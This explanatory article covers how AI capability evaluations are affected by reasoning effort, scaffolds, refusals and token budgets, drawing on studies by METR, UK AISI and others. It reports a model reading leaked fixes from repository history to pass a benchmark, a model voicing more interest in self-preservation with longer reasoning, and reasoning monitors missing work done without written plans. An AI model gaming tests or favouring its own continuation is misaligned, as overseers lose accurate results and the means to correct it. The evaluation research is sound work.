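With higher reasoning effort, newer models sometimes improve, sometimes plateau and may sometimes get worse. Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 on two question-answering and two agentic benchmarks. Higher effort often increased the total solved, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at a lower level. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five more tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76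 to 73 out of 89. Each agentic task ran only once per level, and chance could easily produce a split of eight to five. When they ran a different benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5's scores on a particle-physics analysis levelled off from medium effort upward. At low effort, none of its three sessions scored above 11% of what an expert analysis achieved. The average was 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max. But the three medium sessions ranged from 8% to 89%, so there were far too few runs to rank the upper three levels. A max session cost $69 on average, about twice the cost of a medium one.

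Higher effort can also raise scores by helping a model find leaked answers. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, the history of each code repository could contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A model that works longer on a dangerous-capability test also has more time to find a leaked answer, so evaluators should check high-effort successes with particular care.

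Low effort seems to carry a serious risk of under-elicitation, while the choice between high and max is much less clear. Anthropic similarly tells its customers that gains above high are uneven on Claude Fable 5.2 and that max can cause overthinking on some tasks with Opus 4.7. An evaluator could run a sample of tasks several times at each of two or three upper effort levels, then use the best level for the full battery. Because the average scores are noisy, picking the highest will slightly overstate performance on the sample, but this matters less than missing a real capability, and a fresh run on the full battery would mostly correct it.

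### What a run with reasoning off is for

A run with reasoning off gives a baseline. If a model scores 30% with reasoning off and 70% at high effort, reasoning accounts for much of its performance, and the evaluator has good reason to test whether more reasoning would help. If it scores 70% both times, a larger budget for hidden reasoning is less likely to change the result.

The run also tests what the model can do without writing down its steps. This matters if a developer plans to catch misuse or deception by monitoring the model's reasoning, because the monitor may see very little if the model can do the task without writing out a long plan.

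But turning reasoning off isn't always possible. UK AISI documents what happens when an evaluator selects "none" in Inspect:

| Model | Result of selecting "none" |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking is off |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No thinking at the start, but short notes between tool calls remain |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Thinking stays on |
| GPT-6 Sol | Reasoning is off |
| GPT-6 Astra | The provider rejects the request |
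| Gemini 3 Pro | Thinking stays on, and Inspect logs a warning |

The Opus 5.5 case is the easiest to miss because Inspect leaves the thinking instruction out of the request. The model still reasons, at its default effort unless the evaluator has set another, so someone who reads only the configuration could report this as a run without reasoning. For models that always reason, the closest an outside evaluator can get to a run without reasoning is low effort. That is a useful comparison, but it doesn't show what the model can do without written steps.

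Even when a setting does turn off hidden reasoning, the model can reason elsewhere. It may write its working in the visible answer or in code comments unless the prompt forbids it. Agents can also use trial and error instead. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off, because each extra call had to process the growing conversation again. The model seems to have used the extra calls to work out by trial and error what it could have settled with a little hidden reasoning. To test a model without any written reasoning, an evaluation would have to require a single short answer and allow no tools, which rules out most agent tasks.

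Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off can also exaggerate how much reasoning adds. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text when thinking is off. The tool then doesn't run, and the model may fail the task for a reason unrelated to its ability to reason. An evaluator who doesn't catch this will attribute the failure to the lack of reasoning.

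### Refusals and helpful-only models

Reasoning can also change whether a model answers a question or refuses. It might refuse an innocent-looking question after connecting it to a dangerous project, or answer an alarming one after concluding that it comes from a legitimate test. Gema and colleagues asked models about their own preferences and found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The experiment didn't measure refusals, but it suggests that extra reasoning can change a model's stated attitudes as well as its accuracy.

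An example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a battery has 100 questions. With reasoning off, the model refuses 10 and gets 54 of the other 90 right. At high effort, it refuses 40 and gets 48 of the other 60 right. Its score drops from 54% to 48%, although its accuracy on the questions it answered rises from 60% to 80%. Comparing accuracy on answered questions isn't fair either, because the questions it refused may have been the hardest.

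A helpful-only model mostly solves this problem. If it answers all 100 questions at both settings, the difference between the two scores reflects what reasoning adds to its ability. Running the ordinary version at the same two settings then shows how much refusals lower its scores. This doesn't separate the effects of reasoning and refusals perfectly, since the two versions have had different training, but it is much better than guessing which wrong answers were refusals.

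Evaluators who use the public service usually get only the ordinary version, often with further safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, safety classifiers separate from the model can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.1, and the customer's software can then send the request to another model. In an evaluation, this fallback would mix the answers of two models in one score. Evaluators without a helpful-only version should switch it off, count declined requests separately, and avoid treating the result as the limit of the model's ability.

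Even a harmless chain-of-thought prompt can now cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. An evaluator who adds such a request to a set of tests to raise the score might therefore lower it.

### Adding reasoning to an open-weight model

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further. An evaluator of an open-weight model therefore has to consider reasoning that someone could add later. Adding it can require little data and time. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end graphics processors.

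The original model scored about 27% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, and the new one scored 50%. To make the new model think for longer, the researchers stopped it from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This raised the score to 57%, with an average of about 7,300 thinking tokens, but the gains eventually levelled off. The test has only 30 questions, so the rise from 50% to 57% amounted to two more correct answers, but the improvement over the original model is too large to dismiss.

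Anthropic warns that systems trained on another model's outputs can gain its capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' raw reasoning, which makes those models harder to copy in this way. Developers can still train on the reasoning of open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, which show it in full.

A low score from an open-weight model that doesn't reason is therefore weak evidence of what it could do after such training. Before release, the developer could fine-tune a copy on harmless reasoning examples and run the battery on both versions. This costs very little compared with training the original model, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if someone else does the same fine-tuning later. The maths result may not carry over fully to dangerous capabilities, particularly where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because 1,000 examples can't supply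 much of it. The extra test matters most for older and smaller models, since many leading open-weight models already come with trained reasoning and an effort setting.

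## Agent scaffolds that organise reasoning over many steps

A scaffold calls the model repeatedly and carries out the model's commands between calls. Evaluators can keep this loop simple or add planning, self-critique and extra copies of the model. Better scaffolds produced some very large gains on the models of 2023 and 2024. On current models, elaborate scaffolds often do no better than simple ones, with some striking exceptions.

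### One cycle of a ReAct scaffold

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", introduced the loop that most scaffolds still use. The model writes a thought, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and then an action, which the software carries out with a tool. The software adds the result (the observation) to the conversation and calls the model again.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a recipe website. A recipe for four needs 200 grams of flour, but the site still shows 200 grams when a visitor asks for six servings. The agent has a command line and automated tests.

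The model first reasons that it should see the failure before changing anything. It runs the tests and observes that one fails because the code returns 200 grams of flour instead of 300, which completes one cycle. The model then reasons that the scaling formula may be wrong, opens the file and finds that the code divides six by four with an operator that drops the remainder. The code therefore multiplies the flour by 1 instead of 1.5. The model corrects the operator and runs the tests again. The flour test passes, but a test on eggs now fails because three eggs for four people have become 4.5 eggs for six. The model adds a rule that rounds eggs up, sees every test pass and submits its work.

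A model that had to write the fix in one go could have found the division error by reading the code, but it might easily have missed the eggs. The agent found them only because it tried its first idea and looked at the result.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the thoughts helped on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. They gave Google's PaLM-540B worked examples with or without thoughts. The best prompt with thoughts completed 71% of games, and the best one without them completed 45%. The gap was much smaller on questions that the model had to research in Wikipedia (27.4% against 25.7%), where an ordinary chain of thought with no tool did better than both, at 29.4%. In one common failure, the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

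*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes these gains on tasks like ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. This matters less for current agents, since a reasoning model can think between actions without examples to imitate.

### What planning, self-critique, compaction and extra instances add

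A planning step has the model write out a strategy before it acts. On the recipe site, the plan might include checking the other ingredients after the flour, a step the model could otherwise omit. The weakness is that the model writes the plan when it has the least information about the task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, made a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway. METR guesses that the model tends to avoid un-checking items it has already ticked off.

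Whether planning helps also depends heavily on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web research, files and multi-step reasoning. In one, the model wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out in a fresh conversation. With this scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% on the harder questions, 17 points above its ReAct score. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, scored only 22.6% on the easier questions, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold.

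In self-critique, the model or another copy of it reviews the work before the next step. This should help most when the reviewer has new evidence, such as a failed test. A reviewer that only rereads the recipe code has the same knowledge as the model that wrote it, so it may well approve the 4.5 eggs. When METR looked for stronger agents to compare with its own in 2024, it found that published methods such as Reflexion assumed the agent could submit several times and get feedback on each attempt, which METR's tasks didn't allow. In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator should probably allow such feedback if an attacker would have it.

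Each cycle adds commands and results to the conversation, so a long task can fill the context window. Compaction makes room by shortening or summarising older material. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The test used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a very small window of 20,480 tokens. Control runs ended when the conversation filled the window. In the runs with compaction, the software started cutting once the window was about half full. It kept the four newest tool results whole and removed the middle of older ones. In one run, this reduced an output of 26,684 characters to 512.

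The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72, but with a window of 262,144 tokens there was hardly any difference. The improved condition also included a detector that prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failing command. Lewis didn't test the two separately, so compaction may not account for the whole gain. Compaction may also remove a detail that the model needs later. Short tests with a modern window often don't need it, but an agent that works for more than a day, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's browser test, probably does.

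A scaffold can also run several instances of a model and give them different jobs. In Triframe, one of METR's standard scaffolds, an advisor proposes a strategy, several actors suggest possible actions in parallel, and raters compare the suggestions. The software then carries out only the highest-rated one. Claude Code uses a simple main loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Extra instances use more tokens, and each one has only the information the others pass on. They may also make the same mistakes, since they are copies of one model.

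Starace's third scaffold had a planner, an actor and a rater. With it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% on the harder GAIA questions, 28 points above its 56% with ReAct. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 gained 22 and 19 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained 6 and 2 points, which Starace could not distinguish from zero.

The 28-point gap can't all be credited to teamwork, because the ReAct agent also had a different web tool and no text editor. The gap also excludes attempts that hit a technical fault in Anthropic's service, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. It falls to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. Opus gained about as much from the planner-then-executor scaffold, which had no rater but used the same tools as the three-role one. Starace also ran the models without specifying a reasoning setting, which the software treats as reasoning off, so the written plan may have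 replaced thinking that Opus would normally have done before acting.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Scaffolds are one of many ways to improve a model after training, and these methods are hard to compare when researchers test each on a different benchmark. Ten points on a maths test may represent a much larger improvement than ten points on a trivia quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

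Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On benchmarks of maths and factual knowledge, it beat GPT-3, a much larger model without those tools. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. A model without tools would therefore need more than 20 times Toolformer's training compute to match it, so the gain is above 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

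They could make such an estimate for only one of the agent scaffolds they reviewed, LATS. It had a gain of more than 10 on a programming benchmark compared with a basic few-shot prompt, but made inference about 80 times as expensive. Epoch AI's article of the same title, which summarises the work, reports that some enhancements matched a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute at less than 1% of the cost. UK AISI cites the same 5- to 20-fold range.

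These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to compare published results for models that often differed in other ways. Many of the figures are only lower bounds. On question answering, the larger model that Toolformer beat had used only about seven times as much compute, so the evidence supports a gain above 7 but not above 20. Each figure also applies to particular benchmarks. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not with translation, while more training would probably improve both. It was also unclear how the gains would combine or how they would change as models grew.

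Davidson and colleagues' numbers are now mainly of historical interest. For example, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 9 from chain-of-thought prompting on many benchmarks, but current reasoning models gain almost nothing from such a prompt. Their practical advice remains more relevant. They suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level, because outsiders may later find inexpensive ways to improve it.

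### METR's experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

In 2024 experiments, METR measured how much OpenAI's training after the initial run had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and how much more METR could add with its own scaffolding. The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, server repair, web research and rough numerical estimates. Only two tasks were security puzzles. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point the scores had levelled off.

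METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. Before any training to follow instructions, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing, editing and structured reasoning, and finally had the model generate eight possible actions at each step for a second model to choose from. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The gain from OpenAI's training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

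The difference between the two gains may be overstated. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so 5% was probably below what it could do. METR also selected tasks of middling difficulty for these agents, which tends to exaggerate differences. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and someone with full access to the weights might have gained more than eight points.

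METR concluded that before testing a model, evaluators should make sure it has been competently trained to follow instructions and act as an agent. This is still good advice for testing early versions of a model. The experiments also showed that a scaffold can easily lower a score. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model.

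### A simple scaffold on a cyber benchmark

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2024) reported a much larger improvement. They used InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of high-school-level security puzzles on which earlier papers had reported scores of 29%, 40% and 72%. Their agent used a ReAct loop with one planning step and scored 95%.

The earlier scores came from different models and slightly different sets of puzzles, and Palisade allowed five attempts per puzzle. For a fairer comparison, Palisade also ran the original scaffold on its own set of 85 puzzles. With that scaffold, GPT-4o solved 50% of them, even with ten attempts at each. With the ReAct loop, better tools and no planning step, it solved 91% in five attempts. An evaluation that used only the original scaffold would therefore have missed nearly half of the puzzles GPT-4o could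 solve. Some of the puzzles may have been in the model's training data, but that can't easily explain the gap, since both setups used the same model.

The improvement seems to have come largely from removing ordinary obstacles. The original scaffold cut every observation to 500 characters, showed the model only its last five steps and stopped after ten actions. When Palisade removed parts of its best agent one at a time, the agent solved three fewer puzzles without the planning step and eight fewer without the fixed format for the model's commands. A more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than ReAct with a plan.

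### Whether elaborate scaffolds still beat simple ones

In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted that the gap between simple and complex agents would shrink as models improved. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 scored 48.6% with OpenHands, a full-featured agent whose prompts contained hints for this benchmark, and 39.6% with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Opus 4 scored 67.8% and 67.6% with the same two agents. But simple agents vary widely, and Opus 4 scored only 55.2% with the most minimal version of the team's own agent.

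In 2026, METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, partly because people doubted that the scaffolds could match them. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. In case Claude Code needed more tokens, METR gave it four times the budget, 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

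The products may have been at a disadvantage because their developers built them mainly for use with a human present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also thinks that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the scaffold matters more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in the coding agents Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the result on 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

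The choice of scaffold had large effects for particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because some of the model's responses hit the output limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

Scaffolds differ much more in token use than in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. An evaluator with a fixed token budget can therefore make many more attempts with a scaffold that uses fewer tokens.

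Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger effects in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor and colleagues). Most scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark scored higher than the leaderboard's general-purpose one. On GAIA, though, switching to a specialised scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'. These results depend on using that one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and the specialised scaffolds may not work as well on other tasks. To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and keeping the best result.

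The table sets some of these comparisons side by side. Each row uses one model.

| Model | Test | Simpler setup | Fuller setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent, 39.6% | OpenHands, 48.6% | Dai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent, 67.6% | OpenHands, 67.8% | Dai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 391 tasks | mini-SWE-agent, 93.1% | Claude Code, 95.1% | Liu and Han |
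| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified, about 445 tasks | mini-SWE-agent, 79.3% | OpenCode, 70.1% | Liu and Han |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SWE-bench Verified, 45 hardest tasks | mini-SWE-agent, 46% | OpenCode, 60% | Liu and Han |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks, small window | Full history, 25% | Compaction and stall detector, 43% | Lewis |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GAIA, harder questions | ReAct, 56% | Planner, actor and rater, 84% | Starace |

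On coding tasks, a strong model with working tools and enough context seems to do about as well in a simple loop as in an elaborate product. Several of the large performance gaps between setups appeared where one lacked something basic, such as enough context for the conversation or a way to continue a truncated response. An evaluator will probably gain more from reading failed runs and fixing such problems than from adding more planners and critics.

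This conclusion is much less certain for dangerous capabilities. The recent comparisons mostly cover software repair and general research, and Opus 5.5 already scores so high on SWE-bench Verified that a better scaffold could raise its score only slightly. An agent has far more use for compaction and subagents in a cyber operation that lasts for days. Astra had subordinate agents in OpenAI's browser test, and none of these comparisons shows how it would have done without them.

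A sensible approach is to run the full battery with a simple scaffold, then rerun the hardest tasks with both that scaffold and at least one fuller one, and compare the results. With few tasks, this comparison can still miss a real difference. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator using 45 tasks would detect a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

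## Token budgets, repeated attempts and capability curves

Even with a good scaffold, a model stops when it runs out of tokens, so an evaluator also has to decide how many tokens each attempt gets and how many attempts to run. These choices can greatly affect the results. On its cyber tasks, UK AISI estimated that the longest task leading models complete 80% of the time would take a human about two hours when the models had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when they had 50 million.

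### One long attempt or many short ones

Evaluators can use extra inference compute in two ways. They can give the model one long attempt (serial compute), in which it can build on what it has found and recover from mistakes, or several separate attempts (parallel compute), each of which starts without any information from the others.

For the same total number of tokens, whether one long attempt or many short ones works better depends on the task. Suppose an agent needs about 8 million tokens to trace a bug through a large program. One attempt with 10 million tokens will probably succeed, while ten attempts with a million tokens each will all fail. Now suppose the bug takes only 500,000 tokens to find, but in four attempts out of five the agent starts in the wrong part of the program and never leaves it. One long attempt then succeeds 20% of the time, while ten short ones find the bug at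 least once 89% of the time.

A token budget isn't a direct measure of reasoning in either case. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for following an agent's work through long transcripts, breaks down the tokens from one long research run. The agent spent about 10.7 million of its 14.5 million tokens of new work on self-review and writing up the results, and only about 22,000 on coming up with solutions. This was a single run, and the agent may have done some useful thinking while reviewing its work, but doubling an agent's budget may produce much less than twice as much problem-solving.

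### Five attempts at a two-answer question

Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of attempts, and an evaluator runs five independent attempts. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one is right 99% of the time. If the evaluator takes the majority answer instead, at least three of the five have to be right:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

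So the same five attempts give a score of 99% or 68%, depending on how the evaluator combines them.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can check which answer is right. Software tasks often allow this. A programmer can run five proposed fixes against automated tests and keep whichever passes, and an attacker can try an exploit on a copy of the target. A person with five conflicting answers to a factual question about biology usually has no such check and has to rely on something like a majority vote.

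A pass@5 score of 99% on the yes-or-no question means very little, because five random guesses would include the right answer 97% of the time. Anyone able to check answers could also try both without using the model. Pass@k is informative only when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when the task is to write a working program.

Voting doesn't need a checker, but it helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. If the model were right in 40% of attempts, a vote of five would be right only 32% of the time, although at least one attempt would be right 92% of the time. These figures assume independent attempts, but a model often repeats its mistakes. If it always got only the same six questions in ten right, five attempts would give 60% whether scored by vote or by at least one right answer.

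### A study of seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how these choices affect current models. They ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five public benchmarks. Including the institute's earlier results from two cyber benchmarks, the study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

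| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Models | Token cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Command-line work | 86 | 6 | 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 6 | 30M |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level maths | 12 | 6 | 10M |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 6 | 10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert questions from many academic fields | 100 | 6 | 5M |
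| Cyber CTFs | Security puzzles with a hidden "flag" to find | 71 | 10 | 50M |
| The Last Ones | Simulated attack on a company network | 1 | 5 | 100M |

On the five public benchmarks, the models ran at high or xhigh effort in a simple ReAct scaffold with compaction. They got five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. With no feedback, the models received only confirmation that each answer was saved. With "oracle" feedback, they also received a report of whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. In both conditions, an attempt also ended if a second model judged that the last three or more submissions were all equivalent. The cyber runs followed a similar protocol, in which models received feedback on whether they had completed the task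 but not on partial progress.

In both conditions, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so the no-feedback scores include cases in which the model submitted the right answer and then abandoned it. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Even the no-feedback condition is therefore more generous than ordinary use, where someone has to decide which answer to rely on.

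### How to draw and read a capability curve

A capability curve plots the score against the inference compute allowed. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, attempt i has a final score sᵢ (1 for a success and 0 for a failure on most benchmarks) and first reaches that score after κᵢ tokens. Its contribution at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average over all N attempts:

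S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose an evaluator runs four attempts, each capped at 50 million tokens. One succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 6 million and one after 40 million, and the fourth fails. The curve of success rate against token budget is at zero below 1 million tokens, then rises to 25% at 1 million, 50% at 6 million and 75% at 40 million. With a cap of 10 million, the evaluator would have reported 50%.

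To find out whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

growth rate at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 48% at 25 million tokens and 51% at 50 million, the growth rate is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. This standard is demanding because it requires the last doubling of tokens to add less than about 0.3 points.

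The criterion for "still improving" is also fragile when there are few tasks. FrontierMath had 12 tasks and five attempts at each, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to a model's score in one condition, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. That is enough to classify the model as still improving, even if the success was lucky. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five attempts is also enough.

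Many published scores can't be placed on a curve like this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 earlier sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including papers, developers' documents and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget.

### What larger budgets added

The next table shows the average gain, in percentage points (or points on HealthBench's own scale), when the budget rises from the usual published level to the study's cap. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

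| Benchmark | Usual budget | Study's cap | Gain, no feedback | Gain, oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| HLE | 64K | 5M | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 16K | 10M | 0.1 | 0.5 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. This holds for SWE-Bench Pro but is misleading for TerminalBench, where the increase from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens was very small. Scores rose 1.3 points over that range, which is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The same calculation gives about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro.

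UK AISI's July 2026 post on the same research reports a much larger software gain, of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The figure is larger mainly because UK AISI measured the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper starts at 7.3 million for one benchmark and 16 million for the other, after most of the improvement has happened.

The post also doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase, but it is probably relative. The post gives a gain of about 22% on maths and academic questions, while the paper's average gains on FrontierMath and HLE are only about 12 points, over ranges at least as wide. Models finished at around 66% on the two software benchmarks, so a 25% relative increase to that level would be a rise of about 13 points.

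The cyber results matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular reported that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. All ten models in the later study were still improving on the cyber puzzles at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

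Folkerts and colleagues built The Last Ones, in which an agent has to complete 32 steps across a simulated company network to steal data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the necessary skills. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high average, and the three models in between were still making progress at 100 million tokens. No model that the institute tested completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

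### When feedback overstates ability

Oracle feedback made the biggest difference on HLE, where repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

The HLE result probably overstates what the models could do for a real user. If a model answers the ferry question with 10:35 and the software marks it wrong, the model can try 11:05, then 11:20, and stop once an answer is marked correct. The passenger can't get that feedback before her trip. McFadyen and colleagues removed HLE's multiple-choice questions because a model could have kept guessing until it chose the right option, but feedback also helps with open questions that have only a few plausible answers.

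Oracle feedback is more realistic when a real attacker would get the same information. An attacker finds out fairly quickly whether an exploit works, so a cyber test without this feedback could underestimate the risk. But the test may overestimate the risk if it allows hundreds of failures, because failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders. In a laboratory, it may take weeks to find out that a procedure has failed, and there may be little indication of why. If it is unclear how much feedback an attacker would get, an evaluator should probably test with and without it.

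McFadyen and colleagues also tested dividing the full budget among ten shorter attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, but by less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models generally gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

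The biggest gain was on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, but grading errors may account for some of it. The AI judge scored 17% of a sample of answers more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. One overrated answer in ten attempts is enough for a success, even if other answers are underrated. The errors therefore don't cancel out here, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do on average. The judge for HLE almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

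### Newer models get more from large budgets

The study separates improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves on at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs for them.

Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which leaves out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On the cyber puzzles, the newest model's chance of solving a task of average difficulty at least twice was about 49 percentage points higher than the oldest model's. The difference was 63 points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench and only about 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

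McFadyen and colleagues describe efficiency as a less consistent source of progress, since it improved by a large amount on the cyber puzzles but not significantly on FrontierMath or HLE. Their estimates imply that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solved puzzle as the oldest, or about 40% as many on the puzzles that every model could solve. Newer models therefore reduce the number of tokens an attack requires, as well as making harder attacks possible.

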